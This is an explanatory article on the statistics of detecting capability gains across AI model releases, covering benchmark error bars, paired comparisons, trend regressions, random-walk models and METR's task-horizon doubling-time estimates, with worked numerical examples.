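# Detecting capability trends across AI model releases when individual steps are noisy

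## Why two successive releases are hard to tell apart

A release is an AI model, or a new version of one, with a public release date. The large developers bring out several a year and publish each one's results on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks such as exam questions or bugs in real software. A tester runs the model on the tasks, and its score is usually the percentage it solves. OpenAI, for instance, reports a range of benchmarks with every release to track progress. The gap between the scores of one release and the next is often no bigger than the gap between two tests of the same model, so researchers estimate capability trends, using many scores to work out how fast models improve.

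### Error bars on a single score

Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and model A solves 120 of them, a score of 60%. Those 200 questions are a sample. The people who wrote them could have written 200 others that were just as suitable, and A might have solved 113 of those, or 126. The standard error is the typical size of this chance error. For questions with a right or wrong answer it depends only on the score p and the number of questions n:

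standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For A, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explained this formula to people who test language models and urged them to report the standard error with every score, as other sciences do. At the time, they usually put the highest score in bold instead.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from 53.2% to 66.8%. The 95% means that if testers repeatedly drew new questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate.

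The method is less reliable on small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known success rates and found that with 100 questions, the "95%" intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The method also gives a model that solves every task a standard error of zero, which can't be right. They recommend other formulas, including one that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's interval for model A runs from 53.1% to 66.5%, so the choice of formula makes little difference here, but it matters much more for hard benchmarks with 15 or 75 tasks.

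### Five gains that no single test picks up

Now the developer releases model B, which scores 64% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, √(3.5² + 3.4²), or just under 4.9 points. B's lead of 4 points is therefore about 0.8 standard errors. Two equally capable models would score at least that far apart about 40% of the time. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which here means about 9.5 points.

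Four more releases follow, each 4 points better than the last.

| Release | Score | Standard error (points) | Gain over the previous release, in standard errors | Gain over A, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 3.5 | – | – |
| B | 64% | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | 68% | 3.3 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| D | 72% | 3.2 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| E | 76% | 3.0 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| F | 80% | 2.8 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

No release beats its predecessor by a significant margin, yet F beats A by 4.5 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce less than once in 100,000 tries. F's lead over A is significant because it is five times as large as the gain from a single step, while both comparisons involve the chance errors of just two scores. An evaluator who compared each release with A would have found a significant gain by release D.

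Real scores would not rise this steadily. If B's true success rate is 4 points above A's, B will still score below A about one time in five. A line fitted through all six releases is less affected by this noise than a comparison of the first and last scores, because it also uses the scores in between.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference. On this benchmark, the power to detect a true gain of 4 points is about 13%. A tester who compares the two overall scores would need about 2,300 questions to raise it to 80%, the usual target.

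### Where the noise comes from

The formula for the standard error assumes that questions are independent, which is not true of many benchmarks. A reading test may include a dozen questions about one passage, so a model that misreads the passage loses several points at once. When Miller accounted for this dependence on DROP, a reading benchmark, the standard error of an Anthropic model's score tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34.

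Whether the selection of questions counts as noise depends on what the tester wants to know. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the success rate on the particular questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", the success rate on all questions of the same kind. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. Claims about capability are nearly always about generalized accuracy.

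Scores also vary from run to run. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. The effect is large for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve combinations of model, settings and surrounding software ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software bugs. The best and worst runs of each combination were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Setting the randomness of word choice to zero didn't help, because the computers that run the models also introduce small differences. In one pair of runs, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then phrased the next thought differently. One run then searched a single file and failed, while the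 other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

Frontier models may be steadier than these fairly modest open models, but the problem isn't confined to the modest ones. On one office-software task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a single agent's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across reruns, even though the testers reset the software to the same state before each run.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point gain with 80% power, and 36 runs for a 1-point gain. Those numbers hold only for the benchmark's 500 tasks. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, objects to error bars based on reruns alone. Devstral-2, the best model in the rerun study, averaged 63.5% in one configuration and varied by 1.1 points from run to run. The formula above, which also covers the draw of questions, gives 2.2 points, so error bars from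 reruns alone would be half as wide as they should be.

Scores also depend on the test setup, including the wording of the prompt, the tools, the computing resources and the grading method. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports a test of one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, that varied only the computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limit than with the tightest one. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the differences stayed within chance. Beyond that, the agent could do things that had been impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points. Anthropic, which tested this rigorously only on its own models, advises scepticism about any lead under 3 points unless the setups match. Setups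 often differ, and the research organisation Epoch AI points out that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure trouble.

Adding questions to a test does not reduce the error that comes from how the answers are graded. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines tests in which one AI model grades another's answers. The results shift with the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions, and the usual error bars account for neither. As the number of graded answers grows, the computed interval shrinks but this error does not, so the interval contains the true value less and less often.

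Last, models of similar overall capability have different strengths. One may be better at chemistry and another at physics, so which scores higher depends on the mix of questions. Scores also depend on working habits. On one Terminal-Bench task, some Claude models start by installing the standard data-analysis packages, which uses up the memory when limits are tight, while others write the mathematics from scratch and succeed. These differences are real, and rerunning the test won't remove them. They are noise only when the goal is a single figure for overall capability.

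### Giving both models the same questions

The calculation for A and B did not account for the fact that both models answered the same 200 questions. If the benchmark happened to contain an easy batch, both scores went up, so this luck largely cancels in the difference between them. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by comparing the two models question by question.

Suppose both models solve 100 of the questions, A alone solves 20, B alone solves 28, and neither solves the remaining 52. The totals are still 120 and 128. The 152 questions on which the models agree don't help show which is better, so the comparison depends on the other 48, which split 28 to 20 in B's favor. The variance of the question-by-question difference is 48/200 − 0.04² = 0.238, and the standard error of the lead is √(0.238/200), or 3.5 points instead of 4.9. B is now 1.2 standard errors ahead instead of 0.8,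 which is still far from significant.

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in this way and found that, on most benchmarks, the standard error of the paired difference is roughly the same as that of a single score. Pairing reduces the standard error because models with similar overall scores tend to do badly on the same questions.

Pairing doesn't reduce run-to-run variation, because one model's lucky and unlucky answers are independent of the other's. To reduce it, the tester has to ask each model each question several times and average the results. Wang finds that run-to-run variation is usually the larger part of the noise that remains after pairing, so averaging helps. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant when the tester compares overall scores, by 8 points with pairing, and by only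 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging.

Miller's earlier calculation is less encouraging. Using 198 questions and assumed rather than measured variances, he estimated that the smallest gap a paired test would detect 80% of the time is 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. He used a variance of 1/9 where his own assumptions imply 1/12, and correcting this gives 12.9 and 6.8 points. Even with unlimited answers per question, the corrected figure would be 5.7 points, because the questions are still only a sample. Miller's figures are larger than Wang's partly because detecting a difference 80% of the time requires a larger true gap than just reaching significance. The rest of the difference depends on how much the same questions are hard for different real models, and on that point Wang's measurements should count for more than Miller's assumptions.

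Pairing also requires the results for every single question, and many leaderboards publish only totals.

### "No significant difference" and "no difference"

Without pairing, the 95% confidence interval for B's lead over A runs from −5.5 to +13.5 points. "No significant difference" means only that this interval includes zero, and it also includes a gain of 10 points. A test with 13% power will usually miss a real difference, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

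Showing that two models are about equal requires a different procedure, an equivalence test. The tester first decides how large a difference would matter, say 3 points either way, and concludes that the models are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that range. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adopts this approach, with bounds fixed in advance, from earlier work on output quality. Without pairing, the 200-question benchmark could not show equivalence within 3 points, because the interval would extend more than 9 points in each direction even if A and B had identical scores.

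### Approval one step at a time

Suppose a developer or regulator requires a full safety review only when a new release is measurably more capable than the one before. Release B skips the review because its lead over A is within the noise, C skips it because it is not measurably better than B, and so on through F. Each decision follows the rule, but the only review covering F, which solves 80% of the tasks, is the one done for A, which solved 60%. Requiring an equivalence test at each step would not prevent this, because five changes that each fit within a 4-point band can add up to 20 points.

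Biostatisticians call the reverse of this problem "bio-creep", where each new drug is only slightly worse than the last approved one, but the losses add up over several rounds. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied it for medical software that keeps changing after approval. One of their rules compares each update with the current version, and another compares it with the version regulators first approved. In their simulations, accuracy regularly fell under simple rules that didn't limit errors over the whole sequence of tests, while rules with such a limit controlled the decline. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) adds that the earlier paper's guarantees fail if the patient population shifts over time.

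Rules for general-purpose AI also rely on comparisons with earlier models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the EU's AI Code of Practice requires developers to bring in independent evaluators unless a model is "already proven comparably safe" or they cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar exemption from publishing safety summaries for models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer". The amount of change that can accumulate under these exemptions depends on which earlier model is used for comparison and whether each release replaces it.

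## How pooling many releases reveals a steady gain

An evaluator can plot every release's score against its date and fit a line through all the points, which avoids having to pick one earlier model for comparison. The slope of the line estimates the gain per release or per year. This works even when the gain per release is only half as large as the noise in a single score. Comparing neighbouring releases is then almost useless, but a line fitted to ten releases shows the gain clearly.

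### The slope and its standard error

The usual method is least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. If t is a release's date, y its score, and t̄ and ȳ the averages over all releases, then

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where Σ means "add up over all releases". METR, an organisation that tests AI models, fits a line of this kind when it estimates doubling times.

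The slope is a weighted sum of the scores, and each score's weight is its date's distance from the average date, divided by Σ(t − t̄)². A release at the average date has no effect on the slope, while the earliest and latest have the most. If the scores contain independent noise of typical size σ, the variance of the slope is σ² times the sum of the squared weights, which simplifies to σ²/Σ(t − t̄)². The square root is the textbook formula, found for instance in SOWISO's *Simple Linear Regression*:

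standard error of the slope = σ / √Σ(t − t̄)²

Biologists use the same formula to plan wildlife surveys. In *A Power Analysis for Detecting Trends*, Gerrodette (1987) worked it out for counts made at equal intervals. For n equally spaced releases, with time counted in releases, the sum under the square root is n(n² − 1)/12, so the standard error of the slope is roughly 3.5σ/n^(3/2). Doubling the number of releases divides this error by about 2.8, while doubling the number of questions in a test divides the standard error of a score by only about 1.4.

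### Ten releases with a small gain

Suppose each score has a standard error of 3 points, about what a 250-question benchmark gives, and the true gain is 1.5 points per release. The difference between two neighbouring scores then has a standard error of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points, so the gain is only 0.35 standard errors. A test of that difference has a power of about 6%, barely above the 5% chance of a significant result when two models are equally capable. The later model scores lower about 36% of the time.

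Ten such releases, with invented scores and noise of about 3 points, might score 62, 58.5, 62, 68.5, 64, 66.5, 73, 66.5, 71 and 74.5. Three of the nine steps are declines, and the largest gain, 6.5 points, is only 1.5 times the standard error of a difference between two scores. If the releases are numbered from 1 to 10, their distances from the average number run from −4.5 to 4.5, and the squares of those distances add up to 82.5. Multiplying each distance by the release's score and adding the products gives 119.25, so the fitted line has a slope of 119.25/82.5 = 1.45 points per release. The slope's standard error is 3/√82.5 = 0.33, which puts it 4.4 standard errors above zero.

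The rate is still uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.8 to 2.1 points per release, which excludes zero but includes rates 40% lower or higher than the estimate.

Over many series like this one, the estimated slope would average 4.5 times its standard error. The table also shows the averages for shorter series and the power of each method at the 5% significance level.

| Releases | Last minus first, in standard errors | Power | Slope, in standard errors | Power | Power of the slope if the noise is estimated from the scatter |
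|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 29% | 1.6 | 35% | 20% |
| 6 | 1.8 | 42% | 2.1 | 55% | 36% |
| 8 | 2.5 | 70% | 3.2 | 90% | 77% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 89% | 4.5 | over 99% | 98% |

The last column is usually the relevant one, because the others assume that the tester knows σ in advance. The standard error of each score gives only part of σ, since models also lie above or below the line because they have different strengths. The tester therefore has to estimate σ from the scatter around the line, and a handful of points gives a poor estimate. The remedy is to replace the threshold of 1.96 standard errors with one from Student's t distribution, which is 2.3 for ten points and 3.2 for five. *Models for Power of Detecting Trends* (Gerrodette, 1991) gives an example with five yearly aerial counts of a sea otter population growing by 10% a year, in which this correction lowers the power from 72% to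 42%.

### Why the length of the series matters so much

A simpler method is to average the nine gains. Nau (2014) points out in *Notes on the random walk model* that averaging successive changes cancels every value between the first and last, because each counts as a plus in one change and a minus in the next. The average is therefore the last value minus the first, divided by the number of steps. In the example this is (74.5 − 62)/9, or 1.39 points per release, whatever the eight models in the middle scored.

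The cancellation helps, though. An unlucky score between the first and last lowers one gain and raises the next by the same amount, so the average of the nine gains is 3.2 standard errors above zero. If the gains had independent errors, it would be only 1.1. Least squares reaches 4.5 standard errors because it also uses the middle scores. In effect, it averages the nine steps with unequal weights, about 15% for the middle step and 5% for each step at the ends, so no single score matters as much as the first and last do in the simple average.

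Most of the power therefore comes from the distance between the first release and the last. The n^(3/2) in the formula combines two effects. A series with twice as many releases is twice as long, which halves the standard error, and it has twice as many points, which divides the error by a further 1.4. In Gerrodette's sea otter calculations, detecting growth of 5% a year took eight annual surveys over seven years. With a survey only every third year, four surveys were enough, but they took nine years.

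An evaluator who has no time to build a trend model can compare each release with a fixed first model and detect the gain almost as early. In the ten-release example, this comparison reaches 80% power at the ninth release, and a fitted line reaches it at the eighth. For the six releases A to F, whose gains were larger, F's lead over A was 4.5 standard errors, and a line fitted to all six scores gives 5.3. Comparing each release with its predecessor does not gain power as the series grows, because each test covers only one step.

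The tester can strengthen the fixed comparison by measuring the old model more thoroughly. If extra testing made the noise in its score negligible, the tenth release's lead would be 4.5 standard errors, as strong as the result from the fitted line. But if the old model happens to suit the benchmark, every later release will look worse than it is, and extra testing won't correct this.

### Errors that affect many models at once

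So far each score has had its own independent error. Suppose instead that the benchmark contains an unusually easy batch of questions, which raises every model's score by 3 points. The average score also rises by 3 points, so every y − ȳ stays the same, and so does the slope. For the same reason, a grader who is equally generous to all models does not distort the estimated rate of progress, even though every score is too high. Paired comparisons, in which two models answer the same questions, have the same advantage.

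The error cancels completely only if it is the same size for every model. An error that grows with capability changes the slope of the trend line, and adding releases doesn't correct this.

A change of test setup partway through the series also affects the slope. If the tester switches to better agent software after the fifth release and this raises the last five scores by 3 points each, the fitted slope goes up by about 0.45 points per release, nearly a third of the true gain. Environmental scientists often face this problem because they replace instruments and move measuring stations during records that last for decades. In *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998) calculated how much precision is lost by correcting for such a jump. Including a jump of unknown size in the trend model removes the bias, but if the jump comes halfway through, the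 standard error of the slope doubles. The slope across the ten releases would then be 2.2 standard errors above zero instead of 4.5. The better solution is to measure with both instruments for a while, which for AI models means running some of the old ones in the new setup.

### Errors that persist from one release to the next

Successive models from one developer often share training data and methods. If one scores higher on a benchmark than its general capability would predict, the next probably will too. Statisticians call this autocorrelation and measure it by φ, the correlation between one release's error and the next release's. A run of unusually high scores followed by unusually low ones can look like a trend, so the simple formula understates the slope's uncertainty when autocorrelation is positive.

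In a long series, autocorrelation multiplies the standard error of the slope by √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), or 1.7 when φ is 0.5. The effect is smaller in a short series. For the ten releases, a φ of 0.5 puts the slope 3.3 standard errors above zero instead of 4.5. That is still a clear gain, but a tester who ignored the autocorrelation would be too confident in it.

Weatherhead and colleagues combine the trend, the noise and the autocorrelation in one formula for the number of years of data needed to detect a trend:

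years needed = [3.3 × (σ/trend per year) × √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ))]^(2/3)

The 3.3 is the sum of 2, the number of standard errors at which a trend counts as real, and 1.3, which gives a 90% chance of reaching that threshold. If the noise in an ozone record is 20 times the yearly trend, detection takes about 16 years without autocorrelation and 23 years when φ is 0.5.

The formula assumes monthly measurements. For a series with one point per release, the bracket needs an extra factor of √12, and the result is a number of releases. If the gain per release is half the noise and there is no autocorrelation, this gives (3.3 × 3.46 × 2)^(2/3), or about 8 releases, which agrees with the 90% power in the table. With φ at 0.5, the formula gives 12 releases, while an exact calculation gives 10. The formula is an approximation for long records and overstates the effect of autocorrelation here.

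Because of the exponent 2/3, cutting the gain per release from half the noise to a quarter would raise the number of releases needed only from 8 to 13. A tester who compared just two neighbouring models would need four times as many questions to make up for the same cut.

Estimating φ takes far more data than estimating σ, which makes the detection time uncertain. At the Japanese ozone station Tateno, Weatherhead and colleagues calculated that detecting a trend of 0.3% a year would take 13.6 years. If φ were estimated from two years of monthly data, the 95% interval for that figure would run from 9 to 20 years. Two years of monthly data is 24 points, more than most series of AI releases contain.

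### When chance changes accumulate

A fixed line with scatter around it is only one possible picture of progress. On that picture a release can be lucky or unlucky, but the next one returns to the neighbourhood of the line. The alternative is a random walk with drift, in which each release starts from where the previous one ended:

new value = previous value + average gain + random shock

Progress across releases can be modelled as a fixed line or as a random walk with an average gain, called the drift. The formulas differ only in the error term, which contains just the latest shock for a fixed line and the sum of all shocks so far for a random walk. In a random walk, if one release jumps ahead by chance, for instance because its developer happened to find a better training method, all later releases keep the advantage. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*,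 compare the two models for the costs of 53 technologies, including solar panels.

Suppose the average gain is again half the typical size of a shock. Ten releases provide nine independent steps, so the average step has a standard error of one third of a shock, and the drift is only 1.5 standard errors above zero. Reaching 80% power would take 33 releases. The scores in the middle barely improve the estimate, because each later score already includes all the earlier shocks.

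A series can rise over many years without giving good evidence of an underlying upward trend, as in Nau's example from currency markets. The dollar price of a euro rose between January 1999 and August 2009, with large swings on the way, but the average daily change over 2,669 days was only 0.6 standard errors above zero.

When an ordinary line is fitted to a random walk, the trend looks more certain than it is, because the usual formula gives a standard error that is far too small, by a factor of about three and a half for ten releases. Nelson and Kang, in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, studied random walks with no drift. A straight line still accounted for about 44% of the variation on average, whatever the length of the series, and the standard tests too often indicated a trend that wasn't there.

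Ten rising scores are still informative. Measurement error is the only source of doubt about whether the later models are more capable than the earlier ones. If every score were exact, the difference between the last and the first would show whether they are, even if the scores followed a random walk. Shocks also create doubt about whether there is an underlying rate of progress that will continue, because even if past shocks were real improvements, the next ones may go the other way.

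Changes in AI models' scores probably reflect a mixture of lasting improvements, such as a better training method, and luck with the questions, which does not carry over to the next model. Suppose the measurement noise is 3 points as before, and the true gains average 1.5 points but also vary by 1.5 points from release to release. As an estimate of the underlying rate, the slope of a line through ten releases is then 2.4 standard errors above zero, about half the 4.5 for the fixed line.

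### Telling the two apart

The residuals, the distances of the points from the fitted line, give some indication of whether the scatter is independent or the series is a random walk. Independent residuals switch often between positive and negative, as in the ten-release example, where they change sign six times in nine steps. The residuals of a random walk stay on one side of the line for long stretches. Nelson and Kang found in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (1981) that they follow what looks like a cycle, with a typical length of 0.83 of the whole series, or about ten releases in a series of twelve. A few residuals above the line, a few below it and a few above again could therefore come from a random walk, but also from a curved trend or chance.

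The gains from one release to the next provide a second check. If each score has an independent error, an unlucky score makes one gain too small and the next too large, so neighbouring gains have a correlation of −0.5. In a random walk without measurement error, the correlation is zero. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* gives a common rule that a correlation differs significantly from zero if it exceeds 2 divided by the square root of the number of values. The rule is meant for large samples. A dozen releases have only 11 gains, which puts the limit at about 0.6, so even a correlation of exactly −0.5 would not exclude a random walk. In the example, the correlation is −0.46, close to the expected −0.5 because the scores came from a fixed line with independent noise. But the limit for nine gains is 0.67, so a tester who didn't know where the scores came from couldn't distinguish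 them from a random walk.

Farmer and Lafond had the same difficulty. Their series were often only 15 or 20 points long, and most were much too short for the formal tests that distinguish the two models. So they pooled all 53 technologies and checked which model would have forecast them better. The random walk did better on average, especially over short periods. That is a reason to take the random walk seriously for AI too, although benchmark scores may behave differently from the costs of solar panels and other products.

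When there are few data points, the choice between a deterministic and a stochastic trend has to rest partly on knowledge of the process. MATILDA's *Deterministic versus stochastic trends* describes a researcher who expects a random walk in a learning curve because learners retain some of what they pick up and forget some of it. For AI, the question is how much of the scatter comes from testing and how much from real jumps that later models inherit. Repeated runs can measure part of the scatter from testing. A tester can also report the standard error of the slope under both trend models, and if the gain is significant under both, the conclusion doesn't depend on which one is chosen.

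## Task horizons and their doubling time

The calculations so far used percentage scores, which cannot rise above 100. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fails every task that would challenge a model from 2025, and the newer model solves nearly everything GPT-2 can, so a benchmark of a single difficulty cannot track progress from one to the other. METR instead measures a model's task horizon, which is the length of task, timed on skilled humans, at which the model should succeed half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon of frontier models, those with the best measured capability when they came out, had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

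According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long a model can work, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

### The tasks and the human times

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Sixty-six of them take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 come from HCAST and take between one minute and 30 hours. The last seven are eight-hour research-engineering problems from the benchmark RE-Bench. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to write custom code for graphics processors to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

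To time the tasks, the researchers collected more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours of work. A task's time rating is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. For two successful attempts of 30 and 120 minutes, the rating is 60 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 75. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves.

Sixteen models from 2019 to 2025, twelve of them frontier models, tried each task about eight times. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, the model succeeds by reaching a threshold that represents human performance. The very short tasks, which take seconds, are included for the oldest models. GPT-3 scored 65% on them but solved none of the HCAST tasks.

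### From successes and failures to a horizon

The first stage of the method handles each model separately. It fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on the shortest tasks to near zero on the longest:

probability of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fit uses the values of h and β that make the model's actual successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon.

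Kwa and colleagues write "log" without giving a base. The base doesn't affect h, but it changes β. In METR's July 2025 follow-up, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, a β of 0.25 corresponds to odds that change by a factor of 1.28 each time the task length doubles. Since e^0.25 is 1.28, β must be measured per doubling, so the base is 2. The average β on METR's tasks is about 0.6, so each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by about e^0.6, or 1.8. With natural logarithms, the same curve would have a β of about 0.87.

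For a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts success on 77% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of 30-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so

80% horizon = h × 2^(−ln 4/β)

With β at 0.6, the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, or 12 minutes for the model in the example. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizons. For any other success rate q, the 4 in the formula becomes q/(1 − q). A 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or 18 seconds in the example. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

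If β is the same for all models, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same pace. The measured doubling times are close, at 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 for the 50% horizon.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can have very different success rates on the individual tasks. METR tested GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours. The model solved about a third of them every time, failed about a third every time, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

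The fit also gives less weight to tasks that have close variants. HCAST tasks come in families, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and a model that can do one task in a family can often do the rest. Each task in a family of n tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of nine crosswords counts as much as three standalone tasks instead of nine.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The second stage is the least-squares line from the previous section, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of the score:

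log₂ h = a + b × release date

The slope b is the number of doublings per day, and 1/b is the doubling time in days. For the frontier models from 2019 to 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days, so the horizon grew by a factor of 3.4 a year. The first and last models alone give a similar figure. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. That is 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, or one every 193 days.

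The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 166 to 240 days, or from 4.6-fold to 2.9-fold growth a year. METR calculated it with a three-level bootstrap, which resamples the data at random and repeats the whole calculation 10,000 times. Each round draws as many task families as the full list contains, with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each chosen family, and runs within each chosen task, in the same way. Every model's curve and the line through the horizons are refitted to the resampled data, and the middle 95% of the resulting doubling times form the interval.

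The levels matter because results on tasks in the same family tend to be correlated, like answers to questions about a shared passage in Miller's reading test. Resampling tasks individually would ignore this correlation and make the interval too narrow.

This interval accounts for chance variation in the choice of tasks and in the runs, but not in the choice of models, because every resample uses the same models. The standard error of the slope in the previous section measures how far the releases lie from the line and doesn't account for an error in the tasks that tilts the line itself. Kwa and colleagues also resampled the models, but only in a separate check on their forecasts.

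### Why the slope is better known than any one horizon

Estimates of individual models' time horizons have wide error bars. The January 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The interval for the doubling time is narrower, extending only about 19% to either side. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to errors that the models share. Tasks that take humans equally long vary a great deal in how hard they are for AI, so a test whose tasks happen to be easy for AI overstates every model's horizon. If it overstates them all by the same factor, the estimated doubling time doesn't change.

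The choice of tasks can't affect every model in the series equally. The tasks that separate GPT-2 from GPT-3 take seconds, and o3 solves practically all of them, so they provide little information about o3's horizon. An easy batch of eight-hour tasks raises the estimated horizons of recent models but not of old ones. Errors from the choice of tasks should therefore cancel well between models of similar ability, and less well along a trend line that runs from two seconds to two hours. The bootstrap accounts for this because each round uses the same redrawn tasks for all models, so any error that doesn't cancel widens the interval.

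An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), reached a similar conclusion. It allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, although a systematic timing error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

The slope also matters more than the level for forecasts. OpenAI's o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, about 8 doublings short of a working month of 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, an earlier estimate that Kwa and colleagues use for this example, models would reach a working month 4.8 years after o1. If o1's true horizon were half as long, they would reach it one doubling, or 0.6 years, later. If the doubling time were twice as long, they would reach it 4.8 years later.

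### A regression on five releases

A small example shows how the second stage handles noisy steps. The horizons and their intervals come from the table METR published in January 2026. The last column gives the horizon on the fitted line.

| Release | Date in 2025 | Days since the first | Horizon in minutes (95% interval) | log₂ of the horizon | Horizon on the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24 | 0 | 60 (32–106) | 5.91 | 70 |
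| o3 | April 16 | 51 | 121 (74–201) | 6.92 | 95 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 22 | 87 | 101 (58–170) | 6.66 | 117 |
| GPT-5 | August 7 | 164 | 214 (117–480) | 7.74 | 184 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 24 | 273 | 320 (170–729) | 8.32 | 350 |

The estimated doubling time varies widely between pairs of neighbouring releases. The horizon doubled in 50 days from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, then fell from o3 to Opus 4. It rose at a rate of one doubling in 71 days from Opus 4 to GPT-5, and one in 188 days from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. Every interval in the table overlaps with the next.

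The average date is day 115. The squared distances from it add up to 45,470, and the products of each distance and its log horizon add up to 385.7. The slope of the line is 385.7/45,470 = 0.00848 doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/0.00848, or 118 days.

The releases lie about 0.31 doublings from the line, or roughly 24% in minutes. Dividing 0.31 by √45,470 gives a standard error of 0.00144 for the slope, so the slope is 5.9 standard errors above zero. With five points, the interval extends 3.2 standard errors to each side, from 0.0039 to 0.0131 doublings per day, which gives a doubling time of 76 to 257 days. The doubling-time interval is lopsided because the doubling time is one divided by the slope.

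These numbers are illustrative. METR's own fit uses a different set of models and gets its interval from the redrawn tasks. Five releases are enough to establish growth if they scatter independently around a line, but too few to determine the rate, since the interval includes doubling times of both three and eight months.

If the horizons followed a random walk, the five releases would be even weaker evidence of a trend. The average rate would be one doubling every 113 days, but only 1.8 standard errors above zero, well short of the 3.2 needed for statistical significance. The distances from the line change sign at every step, but five points are far too few to rule out a random walk.

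Judging by the intervals in the table, the typical standard error of a single horizon in the example is 0.46 doublings. If those errors were independent, the releases should lie at least that far from the line, but they lie only 0.31 doublings away. This smaller scatter fits METR's explanation that the errors are shared, though with five points it could easily be chance.

### New tasks, new doubling times

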